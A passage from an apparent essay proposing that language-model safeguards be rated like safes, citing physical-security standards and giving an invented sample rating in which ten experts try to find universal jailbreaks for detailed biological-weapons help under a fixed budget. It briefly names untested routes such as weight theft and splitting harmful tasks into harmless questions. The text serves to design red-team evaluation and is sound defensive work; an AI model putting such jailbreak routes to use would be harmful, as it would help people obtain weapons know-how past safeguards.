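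The European standard defines success just as exactly. For partial access, a block about 125 millimetres across must pass through the hole. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a similar rule for gun safes. A hole of two square inches counts as a break-in at the highest of three levels, and a hole of six square inches counts at the level below. The European standard also states that its results depend on the testers' skill, and it excludes lock-picking from the test. An older edition of a US rule on storing dangerous drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, sets a separate figure for each method of attack: 10 man-minutes against forced entry, 30 man-minutes against secret entry and 20 man-hours against manipulation of the lock.

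A language model could have a rating of the same type. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Sample rating |
|---|---|
| System | The model, its safety classifiers and its account rules, each with a version number |
| Task | Detailed help with biological weapons |
| Attackers | Ten experts working separately, each of whom has found a universal jailbreak for another commercial model |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, which the operator may ban; a full description of the defences; published jailbreaks; open-weight models for practice |
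| Budget for each expert | 40 hours of working time, plus $5,000 for queries and replacement accounts |
| Success criterion | One attack that gets correct answers to at least 30 of 40 unseen questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives |
| Result | No expert succeeded |
| Not tested | Theft of the weights; harmful tasks split into harmless questions |
| Date of test | 2 to 20 November 2026 |
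| Expiry | 20 February 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the system or anyone publishes a successful attack |

At $100 an hour, this test would cost up to $90,000, slightly less than Anthropic paid the participants in its first reward programme. If all ten experts failed, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that a similar expert has less than a 26 per cent chance of success within the same budget. With only three experts, that upper limit would be 63 per cent, so a rating should always include the number of testers. Each rating should also cover only one topic, because protection varies greatly between topics.

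Language models differ from safes in that a jailbreak that one expert finds may work for everyone, whereas a burglar has to cut open each safe separately. If an expert does succeed, the rating should therefore include the hours of searching, the work needed to use the attack again, and the number of days the developer took to block it.

A developer could also have the same system rated with its classifiers at three thresholds and publish the share of harmless requests refused at each. If small increases in refusals raised the time experts needed to break the system from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000, the threshold would behave like a security parameter over that range, at least against those experts.
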